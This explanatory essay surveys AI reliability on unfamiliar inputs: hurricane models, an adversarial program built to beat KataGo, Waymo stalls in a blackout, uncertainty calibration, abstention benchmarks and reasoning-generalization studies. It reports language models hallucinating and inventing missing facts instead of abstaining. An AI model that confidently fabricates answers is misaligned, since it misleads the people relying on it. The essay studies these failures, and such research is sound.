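Learned models now predict hurricane tracks well, but unusual tracks can still be harder for them. DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, predicted storm positions five days ahead with an average error of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the European physics-based ensemble. In September 2026, Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that DeepMind's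 model was also beating the official US track forecasts so far that season. A hurricane's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that an older AI model, Pangu-Weather, predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall but did worse on storms that turned suddenly.

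Wind speed was a weakness partly because the training archives are too coarse to show a storm's strongest winds. Alet and colleagues added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training data, and their model then predicted intensity better than a specialized US physics-based model. Models without that addition still have trouble with wind speed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that a related DeepMind model predicted locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but tended to underestimate peak winds.

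### Go programs and deliberate novelty

An opponent in a game can deliberately create positions that are rare in a model's training data. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself, so it trained largely on positions that its own style of play produces. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo plays better than any human. Amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by steering games towards positions that KataGo misjudged. A human player later learned to do the same.

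Retraining helped only against attacks already known. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences. One used extra training on positions from the known attack, another alternated rounds of attack and retraining, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some defended programs resisted the original adversary, but none withstood newly trained ones. In one case, the attackers retrained their adversary with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won with a slight variant of its old strategy.

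The researchers chose Go because robustness seemed easy to achieve there. Programs already play far better than people on average, and a program that learns by playing faces opponents throughout its training. Yet a program that did well on average against ordinary opponents could still lose nearly every game to one designed to beat it. The evidence is from 2024 and covers three defences, so a better one may exist, but testing a program against old attacks cannot show that it is safe from new ones.

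### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights, while others halted in the middle of intersections and forced drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service.

In Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), Waymo said that its software already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that its cars handled 7,000 of them successfully during a major outage. Occasionally, a car asks remote staff to confirm its choice. Waymo said that the outage caused a surge of these requests and that some replies came late. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the outage also disrupted mobile networks. A procedure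 that worked for an occasional broken light failed when thousands went dark at once. Waymo promised to update the software across its fleet.

The fleet's overall safety record is good. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with the crash rates of human drivers in the same areas, and found that Waymo's cars had roughly 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury. The company did the study itself, although a peer-reviewed journal published it. The result is also an average over mostly ordinary driving, and it doesn't include taxis that block intersections without a crash. Axios pointed out that hundreds of stalled cars would matter far more in an earthquake, flood or fire.

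Fixing a known problem can also take several attempts. In Austin, Texas, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing, which is illegal. The school district reported more cases after a software update, and Waymo issued a recall in December 2025. The US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation the following month.

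## Can an AI system tell when it does not know?

When a Waymo car asks remote staff to confirm its choice at a traffic light that is out, it is treating its own judgement as uncertain. Researchers divide the ability to recognise and act on uncertainty into three tasks: noticing that an input is unlike the training data, giving each answer a confidence that matches how often such answers are right, and declining to answer when that confidence is too low.

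These tasks address different kinds of ignorance. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether a jumper is wool or cotton, the laundry machine can split its confidence between the two. This is a known unknown, because the machine has a category for each possible answer, and well-matched confidence helps with it. The heated vest, with its battery, is an unknown unknown, because the machine has no category for it. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is an attempt to catch such cases.

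### Noticing an unfamiliar input

A neural network that sorts things into classes computes a score *z<sub>k</sub>* for each class, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

*p<sub>k</sub>* = e<sup>*z<sub>k</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup>.

Suppose the machine gives the vest scores of 0 for wool, 1 for cotton and 4 for synthetics. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which gives 1, 2.7 and 54.6, and divides it by their total, so synthetics get 54.6/58.3, or 94%. The probabilities of the three fabrics must add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The result also depends only on the differences between the scores. If the vest matched every fabric badly and scored −10, −9 and −6, synthetics would still get 94%.

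Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating a low maximum softmax probability as a warning sign. This probability is a poor measure of confidence on its own, but it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. If an ordinary polyester jacket scores 0, 1 and 7, its largest probability is 99.7%. A rule that sends every garment below 97% to a person would let the jacket through and catch the vest, but it would miss a vest that scored like the jacket.

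In one set of experiments, a network trained on handwritten digits was on average 91% confident when its input was random noise. Yet when a digit was randomly paired with a noise image, the digit received the higher confidence score about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 95% for a network trained to recognize ten kinds of object and then given photographs of scenes. It fell to 75% for online posts about subjects left out of training, and to 61% when a program that had learned grammar from the *Wall Street Journal* processed blog posts. Using confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs therefore worked worst when those inputs looked much like the familiar ones.

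Detection is even harder when the events are rare. Suppose one garment in 1,000 contains a battery, and a detector catches 90% of those garments but also flags 10% of ordinary ones. For every 1,000 garments, it will raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. Even so, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) described the softmax method as a general-purpose baseline that later methods still could not easily beat.

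There are also mathematical limits on what any detector can do. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended results they first published in 2022. They call detection learnable if some training method, given enough familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, can get as close as desired to the lowest error its set of models allows. The method must do this for every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

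Researchers have proved that an AI system cannot, in general, learn to detect unfamiliar inputs when these can overlap with familiar ones. For example, a folded vest may look exactly like a padded jacket to a system trained only on photographs of jackets. If vests are rare, the best answer to such a photograph is "jacket", and if they are common, the best answer is "unfamiliar". The system cannot learn which case it is in, because its training photographs contain only jackets in both. Even without overlap, detection is not always learnable. For standard fully connected networks, it is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite.

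Fang and colleagues also found that detection is learnable for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training images, and they concluded that developers need different detectors for different situations. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought the earlier theory too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that, roughly, the number of training examples needed may vary from case to case. Under this definition, several of the negative results became positive. However, a developer who doesn't know which case applies may not know when she has enough examples.

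### Confidence that matches accuracy

A system is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and likewise at every other level. To measure calibration error, testers usually sort a system's answers into groups with similar confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n<sub>b</sub>*/*n*) × |accuracy<sub>*b*</sub> − average confidence<sub>*b*</sub>|,

where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in group *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose the laundry machine is 90% confident about 80 garments and gets 72 of them right, which is a perfect match. It is 70% confident about another 20 but gets only 10 right, a gap of 20 percentage points. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 20, or 4 points.

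A low calibration error doesn't make a system useful. If half of a family's washing is cotton, a machine that calls every garment cotton with 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Calibration also depends on the cases testers measure it on. The machine that identified fabrics by the floor underneath them was right 95% of the time in the first house, so a constant 95% confidence was perfectly calibrated there. In the second house, where the machine was right half the time, the same confidence was 45 percentage points too high.

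Confidence is harder to define for a language model. Its softmax probabilities apply to the next piece of text, and a single fact can be worded in many ways, so a low probability may only mean that the model could have phrased the answer differently. Developers can instead have the model state its confidence as a percentage, or ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors. They told it to answer only if it knew, but it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Such disagreement shows that the model is guessing, but repeating the question would not expose an error that a model makes every time.

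### A guarantee for sets of answers

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s, returns a set of answers instead of a single one. The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the model is not calibrated.

Suppose the family labels 99 photographs that the machine did not train on. For each one, a program computes an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the machine assigned to the correct fabric. The program takes the 90th smallest score, which might be 0.7. For every new garment, it lists each fabric whose score would be at most 0.7, meaning a probability of at least 30%. A blurred jumper with 55% for wool and 42% for cotton gets both labels.

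The guarantee assumes that the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Whenever it is, the set contains the correct fabric. In general, with *n* labelled examples and an accepted error rate of α, the program uses the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its sets will be large and less helpful.

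The 90% is an average across all the garments. If nine-tenths of them are T-shirts, the sets could contain the right fabric for 95% of T-shirts but only 45% of jumpers and still meet the target.

The counting argument also requires the old and new data to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 photographs is equally probable. Photographs from a dim basement break this assumption. Their scores may all be higher than the old ones, so a new photograph is no longer equally likely to take each place in the order, and the true coverage could fall to zero even though the sets look the same. The vest is a clearer case because its correct label isn't on the list, so no set of fabrics can contain it.

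Statisticians have found partial fixes. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed that weighting the old examples restores the guarantee if the forecaster knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become and the right answer for a given input has not changed. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès described a method that widens the sets after a miss and narrows them after a success. It meets the target over the long run even when the data keep changing, but someone has to supply the right answer after each prediction.

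### When guessing pays

Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is not known or cannot be known. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and abstaining earns nothing. A system that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

points if it answers. This is greater than zero only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). When a mistake costs as much as a right answer earns, the system should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. When a mistake costs nine times as much, the threshold is 90%. When *L* is 0 the threshold is also 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than silence. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right. That earns 3 points if mistakes are free, but loses about 995 if each mistake costs a point.

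Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, base their account of hallucination on this calculation. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model presents as fact. They extend a proof from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) to argue that the first stage of training leaves a model prone to some errors. Later training should remove many of these errors by teaching the model to answer "I don't know", but developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Most benchmarks set *L* to 0, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, and think that adding a few tests for hallucination would not be enough.

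The arithmetic is correct, but how much hallucination it explains is an empirical question, and some errors fit it poorly. In one test the same paper describes, several models were asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer, 1, can be found from the question alone, so the models were not missing a fact. Rewarding abstention would prevent such an error only if the model detected some uncertainty in its count.

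### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on how training affects abstention. In one of its examples, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A good response would ask for the weight.

A team at Meta assembled 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no agreed answer or depend on personal opinion. Others contain a false premise, leave out essential facts, make it unclear what the user wants, or concern events after the model's training. For three of the datasets, the team deleted everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained. A small language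 model classified each response as an abstention or not, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

In tests of 20 models, abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made hardly any difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

Reasoning training made abstention worse. The team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics, where the reasoning models were better at problems that did have answers. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed level or declined. The models often invented the missing facts. Their chains of thought contained more expressions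 of doubt than their final answers, which were usually definite.

This fits the argument about scoring, but these two models do not test it well. Their developers trained them to imitate worked solutions from stronger models, without directly rewarding right answers. The models may have stopped abstaining because those solutions nearly always ended in an answer. Tülu 3 is a better test because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Imitating good responses and then learning from preferences between responses improved abstention in most situations, though not when the question left out essential facts. Abstention got worse after the next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Kalai and colleagues would predict this result, but it comes from a single family of models.

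*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. If so, part of the problem is behaviour that training could change. Kirichenko and colleagues found that instructing models on when not to answer made them abstain more without causing many unnecessary refusals, but doubted that this would give models a real ability to reason about uncertainty. All the models they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

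### Scores that penalize mistakes

More recent figures come from a benchmark that sets *L* to 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, using an automated question generator. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools, after an instruction to answer only if they are confident. The score is

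100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

and partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. It runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not fully right.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero at launch in November 2025, so a program that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly (39% against 36%), but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest (its hallucination rate), or about half of all the questions. It had been instructed to abstain, which suggests that telling a model about a penalty does not undo habits from training.

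Scores have risen sharply since then. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, mainly because it answered more questions correctly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1* by Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark. The company had removed questions that had become too easy, but this lowered most models' scores, so it does not explain the rise. Contamination from the published questions doesn't seem to explain it either, since models scored almost the same on public and private questions.

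Carbon led because it gave few wrong answers. Its score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and mostly declined the rest. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score implies that it got about 22% wrong. If wrong answers carried no penalty, Fable would beat Carbon by 9 points. If each wrong answer took away 3 points and neither model changed its behaviour, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

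A model that answered half the questions correctly and declined the other half would score only 50 without making a false statement, so the hallucination rate is a better guide to reliability than the overall score. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) instead took the overall score of 54 to mean that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling information. However, a model can reduce its hallucination rate by declining questions it could have answered. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but a lower overall score than Carbon.

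The rise from 4.8 to 54 shows that developers can make models much better at declining to answer, at least on questions like these. It is weaker evidence that scoring caused hallucination, because models also learned more facts over the same year and nobody has compared similar models trained with and without the penalty.

Benchmarks have begun to change as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, which AI companies cite, gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. For a model that gets half the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 20%, these weights make guessing worthwhile only above about 56% confidence. However, a set of exam questions that counts for another 10% of the index still gives zero for both abstentions and wrong answers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber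 Model* reported later in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Carbon on the overall index, but that index combines nine tests and mostly measures other abilities.

AA-Omniscience covers only part of what AbstentionBench tested. Every AA-Omniscience question has a correct answer and includes the details needed to find it, so a model only has to recognize when it doesn't know a fact. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model notices that a question leaves out a fact needed to answer it, as the dog owner's question does.

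## Do language models reason on new problems or repeat familiar patterns?

Reasoning models that invent a missing fact may be following a familiar pattern. Textbook problems about doses nearly always give the patient's weight, and their solutions multiply it by the dose. A model can solve these problems by working out what the question requires or by filling in the usual steps, and its score on ordinary problems doesn't show which it did. Researchers therefore alter familiar problems and check whether accuracy falls.

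### Changing a problem without making it harder

Suppose three shirts dry on a washing line in two hours, and a tester asks a model how long nine shirts would take on a longer line. The answer is still two hours, because the shirts dry side by side. The tester can change the surface of the problem by replacing the shirts with towels and the two hours with five. Anyone who understands the original will answer "five hours" just as easily. The tester can also change an assumption by adding that the line holds only three shirts at a time. The nine shirts then dry in three batches, which takes six hours, so a model that repeats the usual answer of two hours will be wrong.

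The altered problem must be about as hard as the original. If the tester changed two hours to 2 hours 47 minutes and asked for the answer in seconds, accuracy might fall only because the arithmetic was harder.

Altered problems also help with contamination, which makes ordinary benchmark scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model has memorized a share *c* of a benchmark's questions and can work out a share *q* of the others. Its score is

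*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*.

Two models could both score 80% on a test in different ways. One might have memorized none of the questions and be able to solve 80% of them. The other might have memorized 60% and be able to solve half of the rest, since 60% + 40% × 50% = 80%. On new questions of equal difficulty, the first would still score 80%, while the second would score 50%.

Wording affects people's accuracy too, so a fall in a model's accuracy does not by itself show that it can't reason. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox found that hardly any of their students solved an abstract version of this task, but nearly three-quarters solved a logically identical version about who may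 drink beer.

### Counterfactual tasks and school arithmetic

In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on counterfactual tasks, which change one assumption of a familiar task. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in ordinary arithmetic but 82 in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The models usually did better than chance on the changed tasks but clearly worse than on the ordinary ones. They seemed to have learned some general skills, along with habits that worked only on the ordinary versions.

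In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell compared models with people on a related test that involved completing letter patterns, such as working out what *ijkl* becomes if *abcd* becomes *abce*. Some problems used a shuffled alphabet. People still did well on these, but the accuracy of GPT models fell sharply. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that these problems also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models did badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code to do the counting, it performed about as well as people.

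The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school-level word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They reported that 25 models did consistently worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a separate test, they added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, though by only about 17% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

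Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of changed names and numbers on 20 of the original models, all open and fairly small. The 5,000 altered questions came from only 100 templates, and if one version of a question is hard for a model, the others probably are too, so the questions provide less evidence than 5,000 unrelated ones would. When the team accounted for this, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in performance.

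The altered questions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh's team had thought otherwise. Accounting for this removed the significant effect in four of the eight models. One of the eight, Phi-2, no longer showed the effect when it wrote code and left the calculation to the computer, which suggests that weak arithmetic was the cause. For two others, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns.

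The re-test shows that the results from changing names and numbers were weak evidence for a general claim about language models. The other models may still have been affected, since a real drop can fail a significance test. The re-test did not include the irrelevant clauses, where the reported drops were much larger.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Stronger models had little trouble with GSM-Symbolic even at the time. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) note that GPT-4o handled its altered questions well, but they built a much simpler problem that leading models of 2024 failed.

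In one version, Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. His sisters are Alice and her four sisters, so the answer is 5. If Alice has *M* sisters, the answer is *M* + 1, however many brothers she has. Four versions of the problem use different numbers, all 7 or less. Every version takes the same few steps, whereas Apple's 2025 study of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi made the problems longer.

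The researchers gave each version to each model at least 30 times. GPT-4o was right 59% of the time on average, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer. Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always right when she had four brothers and one sister.

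Control questions tested simpler explanations by describing the same kind of family but asking how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. When Alice has four sisters and one brother, the family has five girls, which is also the answer to the original question. Models that nearly always failed the original did well on all the controls. They could therefore read the numbers, treat Alice as a girl and add her to her sisters, but often failed to recognize that these girls are the brother's sisters.

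The control questions are easier by design than the full problem. That difference in difficulty could explain a low average on the full problem, but not why GPT-4 nearly always solved one version and nearly always failed another. The versions also differ in whether they mention the sisters or the brothers first, so GPT-4's answers may have depended on the order instead of the numbers, but neither should matter to a solver that understands the problem. A more serious limitation, which Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge, is that they tested only a few versions of a few related problems.

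The same study illustrates contamination. The Alice problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved it almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a similar, still unpublished problem involving both Alice and Bob. In one version, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has (seven, counting Bob).

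The team then reproduced this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which at first scored close to zero. After further training on examples of the original problem, it solved most versions of that problem but still failed the one with both Alice and Bob. This shows that contamination could account for Claude's results, but outsiders can't confirm that it did because they don't know what was in Claude's training data.

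Reasoning models did much better. Their tests used newer problems, including one about Alice's male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1 solved that one 59% of the time and o1-mini 53%, though their results still varied greatly between versions of the problem. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500, a benchmark of advanced school mathematics, but 0.3% on the problem about friends.

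OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across the newer problems, and their scores varied little between versions of the same problem. Nezhurina and colleagues caution that contamination might explain this too. It might, but the same objection applies to any success by a model with private training data, so it isn't evidence that the model failed to reason. The study's first version, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), reported a breakdown in all leading models, while the 2026 version reports a deficit in most of them.

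### Larger problems, combined skills and new methods

The tests of larger problems, combined skills and new methods described earlier come from OMEGA, a benchmark with 40 programs that generate mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues call these tests exploratory, compositional and transformative, respectively.

Sun and colleagues first tested four reasoning models from early 2025 without giving them extra training. DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini solved nearly all the simplest problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero as the problems became more complex. The models may have learned solutions only for familiar sizes. However, larger problems also require more steps, each of which is another chance to make a mistake, and the models sometimes avoided tedious calculations. In about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses, the chain of thought contained the right answer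 before the model moved on to a wrong one.

The training experiments are easier to interpret because the researchers knew what extra training the model had received. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each test. In the exploratory tests, its accuracy rose by an average of 38 percentage points at the levels of complexity it was trained on and by 19 points at somewhat higher ones. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the trained levels and reached 83% on harder puzzles. But on problems about greatest common divisors, accuracy at the fifth and hardest level stayed at 3%, whether the model had been trained on two levels or four.

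Practice raised accuracy on one geometry skill from 13% to 69%, but accuracy on problems that combined two practised skills typically rose by less than 6 points. In a follow-up comparison in the same paper, some of the original pairs showed larger gains, of 7.5 to 15 points, but these shrank or disappeared when the researchers changed one or both skills. The model could therefore combine skills to some extent, but mainly when they were closely related.

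On the transformative problems, accuracy after training remained low and was often zero. Before the extra training, the model solved 70% of the problems that involved the rank of a matrix (the number of its independent rows) and needed an unfamiliar approach. Practice on the ordinary problems lowered this by 30 percentage points, which suggests that training strengthened the familiar method at the expense of others.

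People can get stuck in the same way. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by one roundabout method. Many kept using it on later puzzles that had a much simpler solution, and some failed to solve a puzzle on which it did not work. Training on a thousand problems of one kind may have had a similar effect on the Qwen model. Leading models are trained on a far wider range of problems, so the Qwen experiment is better evidence about narrow training than about the limits of language models.

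### Two operations on letters

Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on a great deal of text before the OMEGA team trained it further, and nobody outside the company knows exactly what that text was. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on strings of two to six letters. One operation on these strings replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The other moved the first letter to the end. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result.

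For example, replacing each letter of APPLE with another gives NCCYR, and then moving the first letter to the end gives CCYRN. The models got every example completely right when tested on pairs of operations they had seen in training. On new pairs, they got almost none right, even if they had practised both operations in other pairs.

The errors show what the models had learned. In one test, they had practised every pair of operations except replacing the letters twice. Two replacements move each letter 26 places, so APPLE becomes NCCYR and then APPLE again. The models got the intermediate step right every time but the answer right only 0.01% of the time. Zhao's team explains that they followed the most similar pair they had practised, which for APPLE would give CCYRN. In another test, the models had to apply two operations in the reverse of the order they had practised. They wrote the wrong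 intermediate step every time but always got the right answer, because the order doesn't affect the result.

In these models, the chain of thought was a learned sequence, not a general procedure. Their training data contained at most three of the four possible pairs of operations. A rule that any operation can follow any other would fit those data, but so would a separate procedure for each pair in the data, just as Marcus's even numbers fitted more than one rule. It's less clear that the same holds for large language models, which learn from text in which people combine thousands of operations in many ways. That variety should make them more likely to learn the operations as separate parts.

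Zhao and colleagues also trained or adapted larger models, with up to 14 billion weights, and report that the performance of these models, too, depended on how far a test was from the training data. This is a weaker finding than a fall to zero, and few people would dispute it.

The paper supports its argument with a mathematical bound,

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ)/2*n*).

Here *B* is the largest possible error on one example, *n* is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. When a test uses only pairs of operations that never occurred in training, Δ is 1, so the bound is at least 2*B*, even though the error can never exceed *B*. The bound would therefore also hold for a model that solved every new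 problem, so it can't explain why these models failed.

The models quickly learned the missing pair when it appeared in only about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. This is encouraging for combinations that developers know are missing, but less so for those nobody has thought of.

### New maps and longer routes

Small models trained from scratch can also succeed on new problems. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained models to find the shortest route between two points on a grid of 2,000 junctions with some roads blocked. The models gave the route as a series of compass directions, without a chain of thought. The team then tested them on separate maps, whose layout the models had learned from random walks. The models had never practised finding shortest routes on these maps, but they still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

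They did much worse on routes longer than any they had practised. Success fell to 77% for routes of 21 to 30 steps and to 53% for routes of 31 to 40. One possible reason is that a longer route is more likely to contain a stretch the model can't solve. To check this, the researchers split each long route into two parts of a practised length and tested the model on both parts and on the whole:

| | 21–30 steps | 31–40 steps |
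|---|---|---|
| Solved both parts separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Solved the whole route, when it could solve both parts | 81.1% | 58.9% |
| Solved the whole route, all cases | 77.4% | 53.0% |

The share of routes with two solvable parts fell by only 5 percentage points. The larger problem was that the model often failed on the whole route even when it could solve both parts. Generating ten answers and choosing the shortest raised the success rate, but the rate still fell as routes grew longer.

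Success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90% when about 1% of the training data was routes slightly longer than 30 steps. Adding many shorter routes helped little, and adding 80-step routes made performance worse. The model was therefore capable of handling 30 steps, but its original training had not taught it to. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Extrapolation by Association* that the longer examples can come from a different but related task.

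More varied training problems also helped on new maps. With the same small amount of data, Tong and colleagues got 94% success when every example used a different pair of points, and 82% when they used fewer pairs with up to 32 solutions each. They then made a similar comparison by training Qwen2.5-7B on word problems. Its accuracy on profit-and-loss problems rose from 70% to 82% when the training examples covered many different sets of arithmetic operations, but only to 72% when the examples gave ten solutions to each of a smaller number of problems.

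Because these route-finding models could not write out any working, the results may not apply to reasoning models. In a simpler setting, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) found that models that wrote out their reasoning continued to do well as test problems became longer than those in training, while models that answered directly quickly got worse. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy on map problems, but longer solutions remained difficult. The best method, which imitated a standard search algorithm, scored 95% on familiar kinds of maps and 62% on unfamiliar ones.

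The kind of reasoning in the training examples also affects how well models handle new problems. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, models trained on examples with wrong turns and corrections did better on unseen networks than models trained on the most efficient solutions. Padding the examples with repetition did not help.

These results are compatible with the failures on letter strings. A longer route repeats steps the model has already learned, and writing them down helps it keep track of its position. In the letter experiment, the model had to combine two learned steps in a way that was new to it, and it produced the familiar sequence instead.

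### Tests from 2026

More recent work still finds some effects of size and presentation. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (October 2026) trained three types of small model on grid puzzles and changed only the size of the grids. Models trained on small grids lost between 40 and 59 percentage points on large ones. When models trained on large grids were tested on small ones, two of the three types lost only 14 and 6 points, and the third improved by 11.

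*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) tested four language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in late 2025. The models were much better at finding paths through a maze when it was given as a list of connected cells than when the same maze was given as a grid. The grid requires the model to work out which cells are connected, so the two formats may not be equally hard. Most of the models failed with either format unless they were told to reason step by step.

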